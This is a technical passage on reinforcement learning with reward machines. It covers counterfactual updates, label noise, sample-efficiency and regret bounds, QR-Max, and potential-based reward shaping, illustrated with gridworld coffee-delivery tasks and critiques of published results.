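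If the errors on different visits are independent, tabular Q-learning still converges, but to the best policy for the labels the sensor reports. Suppose the sensor falsely reports the office on 30% of steps in one cell, and the agent can stay in that cell by walking into a wall. Once the agent has coffee, staying there appears to be worth 0.3 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.7), or about 0.81. A real delivery four steps away is worth 0.73, so the agent learns to stay in the cell instead of delivering the coffee.

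The baseline would converge to the same wrong values if it computed its rewards from the same labels. CRM reaches them sooner because it also updates the entry for u₁ on steps taken without coffee.

If a false reading moved the machine to u₁ ten steps ago, CRM's current updates are still correct as long as the current label is correct, because CRM updates every machine state regardless of which one the machine is in. But the agent chooses its actions for the wrong machine state and may walk to the office without coffee.

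Parac and colleagues deal with this uncertainty by giving the policy a probability for each machine state. They found this more robust than accepting every event whose probability exceeds a threshold. In a coffee task where a detection was 80% reliable, a threshold of 0.7 worked well, but a threshold of 0.9 rejected every event.

The probabilities also have a weakness, because the calculation treats repeated readings in the same cell as independent evidence. In one example, the probability of having coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.96 when the agent stays in place for two more steps, though the problem had little practical effect in the reported experiments. For CRM, such probabilities would help the agent choose its actions, but a false label would still produce false samples.

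### True samples that are never needed

Some counterfactual samples are true but describe situations that never arise. For example, the agent is never in a coffee cell with the machine in u₀ unless an episode starts there, but CRM still updates this pair of cell and machine state every time the agent leaves a coffee cell.

These entries are harmless in a table because the target for a reachable product state uses only the values of its successors, which are also reachable. But the false samples in the box task lead from a reachable product state to an unreachable one, where the agent stands on the box's cell and the box is still waiting, so the unreachable state's value affects the reachable state's target.

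Neural networks don't keep the entries separate. Bagatella, Krause and Martius (2024), in *Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic*, tested the replay method of Voloshin and colleagues on simulated robots and found it less effective there than in gridworlds. They point out that the method can generate impossible product states, which may harm a learner that interpolates between samples. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate it, because the robot tasks also required more exploration and replay doesn't direct the agent towards new places.

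### A test on recorded steps

A practitioner can check both conditions before turning on CRM. The agent explores with a mostly random policy and records s, u, a, s′ and the label for every real step. The test must leave out counterfactual samples because they would agree by construction.

1. For each state and action that occur in at least two machine states, count how often each next state followed, separately for each machine state.
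2. Compare the frequencies, for example with a chi-squared test. In a deterministic environment, a single disagreement is enough.
3. For each transition (s, a, s′) that occurs in several machine states, compare the labels.

The third step is needed because the vanishing boxes pass the second step. The agent moves the same way whether or not a box is present, and only the label differs.

Small differences take a lot of data to detect. Telling a success rate of 80% from one of 70% takes about 300 attempts in each machine state. If 400 state-action pairs are tested at a 5% significance level, about 20 will appear to differ by chance even if none do, so the level for each pair should be much stricter, such as 0.05/400.

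If the next-state frequencies really differ, samples shared between those machine states are false. When the machine state itself determines the dynamics, as in gene therapy, the agent can still share samples among machine states with matching frequencies. But the cause may be a hidden variable that tends to vary with the machine state, such as a battery that is usually lower by the time the robot has coffee. In that case the product state isn't enough to predict the next step, so the baseline isn't safe either. The variable should be added to the environment state. A difference in labels calls for one of the remedies for the vanishing boxes or, if the sensor is at fault, a better sensor.

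A finding of no difference applies only to the state-action pairs that the agent has tried in more than one machine state. A robot that has never carried coffee to the door has no data on whether carrying it affects what happens there, so someone has to make the robot carry coffee to the door.

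## How much experience can be saved by learning the environment once

If the environment's next state doesn't depend on the machine state, the transition probabilities over product states split into two factors:

P(s′, u′ | s, u, a) = P(s′ | s, a) · P(u′ | u, s′)

The first factor describes the environment and the second describes the machine. An agent with the table of edges can look up the second factor, so it only has to learn the first from experience. This factorization assumes that the label depends only on s′, but the argument is the same if the label depends on the whole transition.

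A learner that treats product states as unrelated has to relearn the environment's transition probabilities in each machine state. Suppose a step east from some cell succeeds 80% of the time, and the agent has tried it often enough without coffee to estimate this well. When the agent first stands in the same cell with coffee, the cross-product baseline has no estimate and starts again. With five machine states, it has to estimate the same probability five times.

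CRM avoids this repetition. A model-based algorithm, which estimates the transition probabilities and then plans with them, can also avoid it by keeping one estimate for each pair (s, a) and using it in every machine state.

### Counting the samples

Consider an office floor with 108 cells, four possible moves and a reward machine with five states. Suppose the learner needs 39 samples to estimate the outcome of one action in one state.

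| What the learner estimates | Number of unknowns | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each action in each product state | 108 × 5 × 4 = 2,160 | 84,240 |
| Each action in each environment state, with the machine known | 108 × 4 = 432 | 16,848 |

Learning the environment once reduces the experience needed by a factor of five, and in general by a factor equal to the number of machine states. Knowing the machine in advance saves much less. An agent that observes the machine state but doesn't have the table of edges needs to see each pair (u, s′) only once, because the machine is deterministic. That adds 108 × 5 = 540 samples, for a total of 17,388.

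These worst-case counts assume that the learner has to try every action in every state. In practice, some product states never occur, and a good policy may not require precise knowledge of states it rarely reaches. The baseline then needs less experience, so the saving can be smaller than a factor of five.

The saving can also be larger, because the count leaves out the steps the agent takes to reach each machine state. To collect a sample in the last machine state, the baseline agent first has to complete all the earlier stages, and it may break a decoration on the way. An agent that shares its estimates across machine states can collect the same information in the first stage.

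### Regret bounds

Regret is the reward an agent loses while learning, compared with following an optimal policy from the start. A regret bound is an upper limit on this loss over T steps, so it covers performance throughout learning, not just at the end.

Lin and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines*, study tasks with fixed-length episodes and reward machines whose transitions may be random. For example, when a warehouse robot reaches the pick-up point, the item is not ready 20% of the time, and the reward machine then stays in its current state. The agent knows the reward machine, including these probabilities, but not the environment's dynamics. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

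Their algorithm, UCBVI-PRM, estimates P(s′ | s, a) from all visits to (s, a), whatever the machine state. It then plans with this estimate and the known machine, adding a bonus to the value of actions it has seldom tried. Each visit to (s, a) shrinks the bonus in every machine state. With probability at least 1 − ρ, the regret is at most

72 ι √(HOAT) + 2500 H²O²A^(3/2) ι² + 4H √(Tι), where ι = ln(6|U|OAT/ρ)

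Here H is the number of steps in an episode, O the number of environment states, A the number of actions, T the total number of steps and |U| the number of machine states, which appears only inside the logarithm.

If T ≥ H³O³A² and OA ≥ H, the bound is of order √(HOAT), up to logarithmic factors. Every algorithm has regret of at least a constant times √(HOAT) on some task, so UCBVI-PRM is close to the best possible for large T.

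Lin and Zhang compare this with a standard algorithm run on product states, whose regret guarantee can't be better than order √(H|U|OAT). With five machine states, that is larger by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. Average regret per step falls as 1/√T, so the standard algorithm needs five times as many steps to guarantee the same average, which matches the factor in the sample count.

The bound describes how learning scales, but it doesn't help in planning a particular run, because for 108 cells, four moves and episodes of 150 steps, the condition T ≥ H³O³A² is met only after about 7 × 10¹³ steps.

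In *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret*, Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues (2024) study tasks that never end, where the aim is a high average reward per step. They assume that the agent can get from any product state to any other. A delivery task that restarts after each delivery can satisfy this assumption, but one with a permanent failure state can't. The agent observes the machine state but doesn't need to know the machine's transition probabilities.

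Their bounds depend on the diameter D, the expected number of steps the agent needs to travel between the two product states that are furthest apart, using the fastest policy. For deterministic machines, one of their algorithms has regret of at most a constant times

√(c T ℓ) + D √(T ℓ), where c = Σ K(s, a) · max D(s, u)² and ℓ = log(log(T)/δ)

with probability above 1 − 3δ. The sum runs over all pairs (s, a), and the maximum over machine states u. K(s, a) is the number of environment states that action a can lead to from s. D(s, u) is a restricted diameter, which counts only journeys between product states whose machine state could come directly after u when the agent acts in s.

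The restricted diameter can be much smaller than D. In one example, the machine's states form a ring, and each event moves the machine one place clockwise or anticlockwise. With 20 machine states and a probability of 0.1 governing the agent's moves between two environment states, D is about 101 steps, but the restricted diameters are at most about 21 because the machine can only move to a neighbouring state.

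If the machine is random and its probabilities are unknown, the agent has to estimate them too. The leading terms of the bound then add one part for the environment's unknowns to another for the machine's, whereas the numbers of unknowns multiply when the agent learns on product states.

Bourel and colleagues also prove that, for deterministic machines, every algorithm has worst-case expected regret of at least a constant times √(DOAT). The number of machine states affects the diameter D, though it doesn't appear explicitly in this formula either. Their proof covers diameters of at least |U|(6 + 2 log O), with the logarithm to base A. With 108 cells and four moves, this means at least 64 steps for five machine states and 128 for ten. A longer task can therefore take longer to learn, even for an algorithm that learns the environment only once.

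They caution that the standard lower bound for MDPs relies on worst-case examples that no environment and reward machine could produce, because the transition probabilities in those examples don't factorise. The factor √|U| therefore separates the guarantees of the two kinds of algorithm, and a standard product-state algorithm may do better than its guarantee on a real product MDP.

### QR-Max

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi, 2025) builds the factorisation into R-Max, a model-based algorithm that Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2003. R-Max assumes that any action the agent hasn't tried often enough leads to the highest possible return, so the agent favours unfamiliar actions until it has enough data to replace this assumption with an estimate.

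Their algorithm, QR-Max, works as follows:

1. Set every entry q(s, u, a) to R_max / (1 − γ), where R_max is the largest possible reward. With γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, this is 10.
2. In product state (s, u), take the action with the highest entry. There are no random moves.
3. Add the outcome to the counts for (s, a), which ignore the machine state, and to separate counts for (u, s′).
4. When (s, a) has 39 samples or (u, s′) has one, treat it as known and recompute all entries by planning with the estimated model. Anything unknown keeps its optimistic value.

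QR-Max needs to observe the machine state but doesn't need the table of edges. A second version, QR-MaxRM, has the table and also uses counterfactual samples.

The guarantee for QR-Max is of the type called "probably approximately correct". With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of steps on which its policy falls short of optimal by more than ε is at most of order

(hN/p) log(N/δ), where N = |S||A|m + |S||U|k

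An environment pair becomes known after m samples and a machine pair after k. The planning horizon h, the number of steps after which further rewards hardly matter, is about (1/(1 − γ)) ln(2R_max / (ε(1 − γ))), and p = ε(1 − γ) / (2R_max). With m = 39 and k = 1, N is the 17,388 calculated above. For R-Max on product states, N would be |S||U||A|m.

The experiments use a far smaller m than the proof requires. For γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and the 108-cell floor, the formula in the proof gives about 12.5 million samples per pair for the reward estimates alone. Trapasso and colleagues chose m = 39 by experiment, so the guarantee doesn't cover the agents they tested.

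QR-Max doesn't change the reward or the available policies, so the optimal policy stays the same. But the agent may settle on a different policy, because it stops collecting data on a state-action pair after 39 samples. With 39 samples, an estimate of an 80% success rate is typically off by about 0.06, and QR-Max never corrects the error. Q-learning with a suitably shrinking learning rate would keep improving its estimate.

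For continuous states, a variant called Bucket-QR-Max uses a hash function to group similar states into buckets and treats each bucket as one state. Its guarantee holds only if all states in a bucket are close together, which the hash function makes likely but doesn't ensure. On continuous versions of Frozen Lake and the office tasks, it came close to optimal in about 50 episodes, while a deep Q-network needed more than 500.

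### What the headline comparison mixes together

Trapasso and colleagues compared the methods on three main tasks, each with its own map and moves that sometimes slip. On an open 10 × 10 grid, the agent fetches a letter and then coffee and takes both to the office. On a 12 × 9 office floor, it visits four locations in order, collects mail and coffee in either order, and goes to the office. The third map is a 15 × 15 maze with two coffee machines. The table gives the average number of training steps to an optimal policy over 10 runs.

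| Map | QR-MaxRM | QR-Max | R-Max | QRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid | 4,150 | 14,483 | 49,759 | 162,040 |
| Office floor | 3,125 | 24,222 | 272,080 | 225,140 |
| Maze | 5,630 | 20,150 | 82,000 | 9,910,340 |

A policy counts as "optimal" here if a statistical test on 10,000 episodes per policy found no significant difference between it and the policy computed with full knowledge of the environment. Training stopped the first time a policy passed.

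QRM needed 39, 72 and 1,760 times as many steps as QR-MaxRM. These ratios don't measure the value of counterfactual updates, because both algorithms make them. The two algorithms differ in other ways:

- QR-MaxRM keeps a model. When it learns something new, planning carries the consequences to every product state at once. QRM changes one entry per machine state after each step, so value spreads slowly.
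- QR-MaxRM explores systematically because untried actions look attractive. QRM takes a random action 10% of the time and otherwise follows its current estimates.

To isolate the effect of reuse, we have to compare each algorithm with a version that lacks it. Trapasso and colleagues report figures for this comparison on five office tasks and three maps of increasing size, averaged over 30 runs. QRM differs from Q-learning only in its counterfactual updates, and R-MaxRM extends R-Max only by adding the same kind of updates. The next table shows how many times more steps the version without reuse needed, with the range across the three maps.

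| Task | Non-terminal machine states | Q-learning compared with QRM | R-Max compared with R-MaxRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver coffee | 2 | 1.5–1.9 | 2.7–2.9 |
| Deliver mail | 2 | 1.5–1.6 | 1.8–3.0 |
| Deliver both | 4 | 2.6–2.9 | 3.5–5.4 |
| Visit four locations in order | 4 | 3.3–3.6 | 3.8–4.6 |
| Visit four locations, then deliver both | 8 | 5.5–6.1 | 9.5–12.3 |

Reuse reduces the experience needed by a factor of 1.5 to 6 for Q-learning and 1.8 to 12 for R-Max. Both savings grow with the number of machine states, as expected from the sample count. Trapasso and colleagues' figures don't support the 10- to 50-fold reduction they attribute to knowing the machine.

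For R-Max, the saving factor is often larger than the number of machine states, which fits the earlier point about walking. On the largest map, even the policy computed with full knowledge of the environment completes the eight-state task in only 6.55% of episodes. R-Max must repeatedly complete the early stages to collect samples in the late ones, while R-MaxRM can learn about the late stages from its first steps.

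Both QR-Max and R-MaxRM share experience, QR-Max through a common count and R-MaxRM by copying each step to all machine states. They should therefore perform similarly, and they do. On the smallest map, delivering both items took QR-Max 30,325 steps and R-MaxRM 28,682. Across all 15 combinations of map and task, R-MaxRM needed from a third fewer steps than QR-Max to about 1% more. This agrees with the sample count, in which knowing the machine adds little once the agent shares its experience.

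### Why QR-MaxRM is faster still

The results for QR-MaxRM are harder to explain. It already shares every environment sample through the common count, so counterfactual copies add no new information about the environment. Yet R-MaxRM, which also has access to the reward machine, took 2.0 to 2.8 times as many steps as QR-MaxRM on the tasks with two machine states, 3.8 to 5.1 times as many with four, and 7.4 to 8.8 times as many with eight.

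These factors are close to the number of machine states, which suggests that QR-MaxRM counts each real step once per machine state. According to the PyPI description of Trapasso's software, *Multi-Agent RLRM Framework*, QR-MaxRM applies the same updates to real and counterfactual transitions, which supports this reading. With eight machine states, a pair (s, a) would then reach 39 samples after five real attempts.

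The total number of steps supports the same conclusion. QR-MaxRM needed 3,125 steps on the office floor, which is enough to try at most 80 of the 432 state-action pairs 39 times each.

If this explanation is right, much of QR-MaxRM's lead over QR-Max comes from trusting its estimates after fewer real attempts. The copies all contain the same s′, so they are not independent samples. When a move succeeds 80% of the time, five attempts in a row will all succeed about a third of the time, and the model would then record no chance of slipping. The policies still passed the test in these gridworlds. In a task where rare slips do serious harm, the algorithm would need a threshold that counts only real attempts. QR-Max with a lower threshold would probably learn about as fast, but this has not been tested.

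The published figures for QR-MaxRM also differ between tables. For the eight-state task on the two larger maps, Trapasso and colleagues report 8,396 and 14,717 steps in one table but 3,767 and 5,806 in another. The figures for QR-Max, R-Max and QRM are the same in both.

### The nearer coffee machine

In the maze, delivering coffee from the better machine earns a reward of 1,000, and delivering coffee from the regular machine, which is nearer, earns 1. The best route with the better coffee takes 57 steps, so with γ = 0.9 its return is 1,000 × 0.9⁵⁶, or about 2.7. The return from the regular coffee is at most 1, however short the route, so the optimal policy is to fetch the better coffee.

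Toro Icarte and colleagues proved that QRM converges to this policy in the limit, but QRM took 9.9 million steps on average. Once the agent has learned to deliver the regular coffee, nine out of ten of its moves follow that route, and reaching the better machine takes a long detour of mostly random moves.

Counterfactual updates don't solve this problem. They teach the agent that delivering the better coffee gives a reward of 1,000, and how to reach the office with it. But this value can't influence the agent's choices at the start of an episode until the agent steps onto the better coffee machine's cell and the update for that step connects the two reward machine states.

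R-Max needed 82,000 steps on this map without any reuse, about 120 times fewer than QRM. It explores optimistically, so it visits untried parts of the maze, including the better coffee machine. The three versions of UCBVI, which also explore optimistically and don't share experience between machine states, needed between 80,160 and 101,120 steps. Most of QR-MaxRM's 1,760-fold advantage here therefore comes from exploration. With a budget of one million steps, a QRM agent that learned at the average rate would still be delivering the regular coffee when training stopped, although the optimal policy and the convergence guarantee were the same throughout.

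## Computing a shaping reward from the machine

Reward shaping can give ordinary Q-learning some of the optimism that helped R-Max in the maze with two coffee machines. It adds an extra reward to every step, computed from a potential Φ that assigns a number to each product state:

r′ = r + γΦ(s′, u′) − Φ(s, u)

Here r is the machine's own reward and r′ is the shaped one. Every terminal state has a potential of 0. The formula comes from *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), which proves that shaping this way preserves the optimal policies and describes how to build potentials from distances and subgoals. A reward machine's edges already specify the subgoals, so a program can compute the potential before the agent acts.

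*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a reward machine is not itself a shaping method. But once the machine state is part of the agent's state, a potential over machine states is a fixed function of the agent's state, so the 1999 formula applies unchanged.

### Solving the machine as a small decision problem

Camacho and colleagues introduced this construction in 2019, and Toro Icarte and colleagues use it in their 2022 paper. They treat the machine as an MDP of its own. Its states are the machine states, and each set of events is an action that moves the machine along the matching edge and earns that edge's reward. This small MDP has no randomness and ignores the environment. Value iteration finds the best return from each machine state:

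1. Set v(u) = 0 for every machine state, including the terminal ones.
2. For every non-terminal u, replace v(u) with the maximum over σ of δᵣ(u, σ) + γ v(δᵤ(u, σ)).
3. Repeat step 2 until no value changes.

The discount factor has to be below 1. The machine also has to be simple, because the rewards of a general machine depend on environment states and actions that this small MDP leaves out. The eight events in the office vocabulary form 256 possible sets, but the program only has to check one set for each combination of edge and reward, because sets that share both give the same result.

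For the coffee machine with γ = 0.9, the first pass raises v(u₁) to 1, the second raises v(u₀) to 0.9, and the third changes nothing.

These values assume the agent can trigger any event in a single step. A real agent has to walk, which delays its rewards, so if rewards are never negative, no policy can earn more than v(u) from any cell. The bound can be loose. If the office is 30 steps from the coffee, an agent that has just picked up coffee can earn at most 0.9²⁹, or about 0.05, while v(u₁) is 1.

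Toro Icarte and colleagues use the negatives of these values as potentials, so Φ(u₀) = −0.9 and Φ(u₁) = −1. The table compares these potentials with those of the opposite sign. "Wait" means any step that leaves the machine state unchanged, including a step towards the coffee.

| Step | Machine's reward | Shaped reward with Φ = −v | Shaped reward with Φ = v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait in u₀ | 0 | 0.09 | −0.09 |
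| Fetch coffee | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Break a decoration in u₀ | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Wait in u₁ | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Deliver coffee | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Break a decoration in u₁ | 0 | 1 | −1 |

With the negative sign, for example, waiting in u₀ adds 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09, and fetching coffee adds 0.9 × (−1) + 0.9 = 0.

Neither column looks like sensible incentives. With the negative sign, the agent gets a reward for breaking decorations, as Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge, and with the positive sign it gets nothing for a delivery. They argue that the negative sign encourages the agent to collect coffee, because waiting earns 0.1 with coffee and only 0.09 without. But the step that collects the coffee earns 0, less than waiting.

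Over a whole episode these differences cancel. With the negative sign, an agent that waits forever without coffee collects 0.09 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9 in shaping rewards. An agent that fetches coffee on its first step and then waits forever collects 0 + 0.9 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.9), which is also 0.9. Breaking a decoration on the first step adds 0.9 as well. Shaping therefore can't favour one of these plans over another once the agent's estimates are correct, and can only affect learning while they are still wrong.

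### Counting edges to acceptance

An older construction uses only d(u), the distance from state u to acceptance, which can be found by breadth-first search through the automaton. Camacho and colleagues developed automaton-based shaping in 2017 and 2018 for rewards written in LTL over finite sequences. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) credits them with giving the agent correct and useful feedback early in learning, which is hard when a formula applies only to a whole episode.

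In the coffee machine, d(u₁) = 1 and d(u₀) = 2. There are several ways to turn such counts into a potential. Balakrishnan, Jakšić and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Automata-encoded Objectives*, restate one that Lavaei, Somenzi and colleagues proposed in 2020:

Φ(u) = κ (d(u) − d(u₀)) / (1 − d_max)

The accepting state has a potential of 1, d_max is one more than the largest finite distance, and the designer chooses the constant κ. For the coffee machine, d_max is 3, so Φ(u₀) = 0 and Φ(u₁) = κ/2. In this version, the agent's reward is the difference Φ(u′) − Φ(u), without the discount factor. Fetching coffee earns κ/2, delivering it earns 1 − κ/2, and waiting earns nothing.

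If a machine gives a reward of 1 on acceptance and 0 before, edge counts and value iteration put its states in the same order, because v(u) = γ^(d(u) − 1). This formula gives the values 0.9 and 1 for the coffee machine's states.

The edge count and value iteration differ when the rewards do. In the maze, delivering one coffee earns a reward of 1,000 and delivering the other earns 1. An agent holding either coffee is one edge from the end, so the edge count gives both states the same value. If the agent can't swap one coffee for the other, value iteration gives them 1,000 and 1. Value iteration also works for tasks that never end. For example, a machine that gives a reward of 1 for each completed lap between two points has no accepting state to measure a distance to, but value iteration still gives its two states values of about 4.7 at the start of a lap and 5.3 halfway through.

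Steps to the accepting state can be counted along the shortest path or along the longest path that doesn't repeat a state. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2020), in which agents learn the automaton from recorded events, considers both. The two counts are equal in the coffee machine but can differ when a task offers several routes.

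If the agent is unsure which state the machine is in, it can average the potential over its beliefs, as Parac and colleagues do with shortest-path distances. An agent that believes it has coffee with probability 0.65 is on average 0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 2 = 1.35 edges from acceptance. Any error in the beliefs also affects the average. In the earlier example where the agent stayed on one cell and its belief rose to 0.96, the average distance would drop to 1.04 edges, and the agent would receive a shaping reward despite making no progress.

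### Why a fixed potential acts like different initial values

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains what shaping does during learning. He compares two Q-learning agents with the same learning rate:

- The shaped agent starts with entries Q₀ and receives the shaping reward at every step.
- The unshaped agent receives only the original reward, but each of its entries starts at Q₀ + Φ, where Φ is the potential of that entry's state.

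If both agents process the same sequence of steps, every update changes their entries by the same amount. To see why, write x for a product state, x′ for its successor and q for the shaped agent's table. The shaped agent's update is proportional to

r + γΦ(x′) − Φ(x) + γ max q(x′, a′) − q(x, a)

Suppose the unshaped agent's entries have so far stayed exactly Φ above these. Its update is then proportional to

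r + γ max [ q(x′, a′) + Φ(x′) ] − [ q(x, a) + Φ(x) ]

The potential Φ(x′) is the same for every next action, so we can move it outside the maximum, and the two expressions become identical. The gap between the tables therefore remains Φ after each update. If x′ is terminal, both maxima disappear and Φ(x′) is 0, so the same result holds.

The two agents also behave alike. The gap is the same for every action in a given state, so it doesn't change which action has the highest entry or the differences between entries. An ε-greedy agent depends only on which action has the highest entry, while a softmax agent chooses actions with probabilities based on the differences.

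For tabular learning, Wiewiora concludes that it's simpler to initialise the table with the potential and leave the rewards unchanged. The result also covers Sarsa, an on-policy relative of Q-learning. It doesn't cover potentials that change during training, because no single choice of initial values can reproduce their effect.

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) draws a similar lesson from later work on ε-greedy agents. How efficiently these agents learn depends on how optimistic their initial values are relative to the potential, and shaping has no direct effect. The paper notes, however, that some forms of shaping provably help model-based learners.

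### Choosing the sign

Wiewiora's theorem gives a way to choose between Φ = −v and Φ = v. The argument below follows from the theorem and differs from the reason Toro Icarte and colleagues give for the negative sign.

Initial values should be optimistic, but only slightly. If they are too low, the first action that does better than expected looks best, and the agent may keep repeating it. Wiewiora cites results showing that finding a goal can then take time exponential in the number of states and actions, while optimistic values make it polynomial in deterministic environments. If the values are much too high, the agent explores everything but needs many updates to bring them down. The lowest known upper bound is therefore a good starting point. Here, that bound can be computed from the machine and is 0.9 in u₀ and 1 in u₁.

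The next table adds each potential to the initial entries to find the equivalent starting point without shaping.

| Initial entries | Potential | Equivalent start in u₀ | Equivalent start in u₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | −v | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | v | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −v | −0.9 | −1.0 |
| 0 | v | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Toro Icarte and colleagues set every initial entry to 2 in their gridworld experiments. The negative sign is right for that start because it removes most of the excess optimism, which the agent would have to unlearn without shaping. Even with α = 1, each round of updates lowers a typical entry in u₀ by only about 10% until real outcomes reach it, so getting from 2 to 1.1 takes about six rounds. If the entries start at 0, the positive sign is right, and it matches the bounds exactly.

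Müller and Kudenko (2025) observe in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that when all entries equal Q_init, the first target for a non-terminal step is r′ + γQ_init. The entry therefore rises if r′ is greater than (1 − γ)Q_init and falls if it is smaller. With γ = 0.9, this threshold is 0.2 for initial values of 2, and 0 for initial values of 0. For a step into a terminal state, the target is r′ alone, so the threshold is Q_init.

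The table shows how much each entry changes in its first update with α = 0.5.

| Step | Start 2, Φ = −v | Start 0, Φ = v | Start 0, Φ = −v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait in u₀ | −0.055 | −0.045 | +0.045 |
| Fetch coffee | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Break a decoration in u₀ | −0.55 | −0.45 | +0.45 |
| Wait in u₁ | −0.05 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Deliver coffee | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Break a decoration in u₁ | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

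Starting entries at 0 with the positive sign gives the best pattern of values. Waiting lowers an entry slightly and breaking a decoration lowers it a lot, while fetching and delivering coffee keep it at the highest value. The agent therefore tries new actions after one that lowers its entry, but keeps returning to actions that make progress.

Starting at 0 with the negative sign does the opposite in u₀. Waiting raises its entry, so the agent tends to repeat whatever it tried first. Breaking a decoration raises its entry ten times as much, so an agent that has broken one will at first choose to do it again. Fetching coffee looks worse than either. Delivering the coffee is still the optimal policy, but the agent has to discover this through random moves.

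Starting at 2 with the negative sign also leads the agent to try every action, since no entry rises above its initial value. But fetching coffee lowers its entry more than waiting does, because the equivalent start is higher in u₀ than in u₁ even though the true bound is lower in u₀. This mismatch grows with the length of the task. If the initial machine state is ten edges from acceptance, its bound is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, but the equivalent start is 2 − 0.39 = 1.61. With the positive sign and a start of 0, the equivalent start equals the true bound in every machine state.

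The designer can get the same effect from any initial value Q_init by setting Φ(u) = v(u) − Q_init for the non-terminal states. Müller and Kudenko's proposal to shift the potential by a constant gives this formula when ordinary steps earn no reward. With Q_init = 2, the potentials are −1.1 and −1, and the equivalent initial values are 0.9 and 1. Fetching coffee then earns a shaping reward of 0.2, equal to the threshold, while waiting in u₀ earns 0.11, which is below it.

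Müller and Kudenko warn that the shift leaves terminal potentials at 0, so every step that ends an episode receives a large bonus or penalty. This may lead the agent to seek any ending or avoid all of them. By Wiewiora's theorem, the matching initial values offset this effect in tabular Q-learning, but a method that doesn't start from known Q-values lacks this offset.

They also show how much the initial values matter when the potential is perfect. In a 25 × 25 gridworld, they used each state's optimal value as its potential. Agents with initial values of 1 or −1 failed to converge within 100,000 steps. Agents that started at exactly 0 converged quickly but then performed unsteadily, and initial values within 0.01 of zero solved that problem.

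Deep Q-networks complicate the choice because nobody sets their initial outputs state by state. The outputs usually start close to zero, which would make the negative sign pessimistic. This may be partly why shaping didn't help Toro Icarte and colleagues in continuous domains, though their experiments don't separate it from other causes.

### Shaping counterfactual samples

CRM generates one sample for every machine state ū, and each sample needs its own shaping reward:

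r̄′ = r̄ + γΦ(ū′) − Φ(ū)

The potentials are those of the sample's machine state and its successor, which usually differ from those of the real machine state. Take the agent that steps into the office without coffee, with γ = 0.9 and Φ = −v:

| Machine state | Next machine state | Machine's reward | Shaping reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (real) | u₀ | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| u₁ (counterfactual) | terminal (success) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

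An environment wrapper that adds the shaping reward before CRM runs can easily get this wrong. It would compute 0.09 from the real step and add it to both samples, so the total reward for the u₁ sample would be 1.09 instead of 2.

In this example, the mistake weakens the signal but doesn't reverse it. Suppose the agent gathers all its experience without coffee. With correct shaping, a delivery that takes n steps from u₁ has a value of 1 + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹, compared with 1 for waiting forever. With the mistake, the values are 0.9 + 0.19 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ and 0.9, so the advantage of delivering shrinks by about four fifths. The shaping rewards no longer match the potentials of the states they apply to, so the guarantee about optimal policies doesn't cover them.

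Each sample also needs its own check for termination. In the table above, the sample for u₁ ends in a terminal machine state, so its successor's potential is 0 even though the real episode continues. When an agent with coffee enters the office, the real episode ends, but the sample for u₀ stays in u₀ and uses Φ(u₀) as its successor's potential. If the environment state s′ itself is terminal, the successor's potential is 0 in every sample.

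Wiewiora's theorem also applies to CRM, because it holds for any sequence of samples and CRM only makes the sequence longer. Tabular CRM with the negative potentials and initial values of 2 therefore learns exactly as unshaped CRM would with initial values of 1.1 and 1.0. Adding shaping to CRM in the office gridworld amounts to choosing better initial values.

### When automaton distance carries no information

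A potential over machine states has the same value in every cell, so it carries no information about where the coffee is. Every step that doesn't trigger an edge earns the same shaping reward, whether it leads towards the next subgoal or away from it.

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested this with a task on a 25 × 25 grid, where the agent must visit regions in three corners in a fixed order. An agent with the edge-count potential of Lavaei and colleagues learned nothing useful in 50,000 training epochs, and neither did one rewarded only for completing the task. The potential gives no guidance until the agent has reached the first region by chance, which is the hard part.

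In some tasks, even triggering an edge yields no information. Suppose the agent must reach a region within four steps. The automaton counts the steps taken with states q₀ to q₃, and the agent can enter the region from any of them, so all four are one edge from acceptance. The edge-count potential therefore stays the same as the count increases, and the shaping reward is 0. Value iteration doesn't help, because it assigns 1 to all four states. With γ = 0.9 and the negative sign, a step that misses the region earns 0.1 from q₀, q₁ or q₂. From q₃ it earns 1, because it passes the deadline and ends the episode. In both cases, the reward doesn't depend on the direction of the step.

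Using the longest path doesn't help either. It gives the states distances of 4, 3, 2 and 1, so the potential changes, but every move that misses the region advances the clock in the same way. In Balakrishnan and colleagues' version of the task, on a 6 × 6 grid with a deadline of 15 steps, the edge-count potential performed exactly as well as no shaping.

Edge counts can also mislead, because they treat every edge as equally hard. Another of their tasks lets the agent reach region D by visiting either A and then B, or C. The automaton looks like this:

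| Automaton state | Shortest path to acceptance | Longest path without repeats |
|---|---|---|
| q₀ (start) | 2 | 3 |
| q₁ (A visited) | 2 | 2 |
| q₂ (B or C visited) | 1 | 1 |

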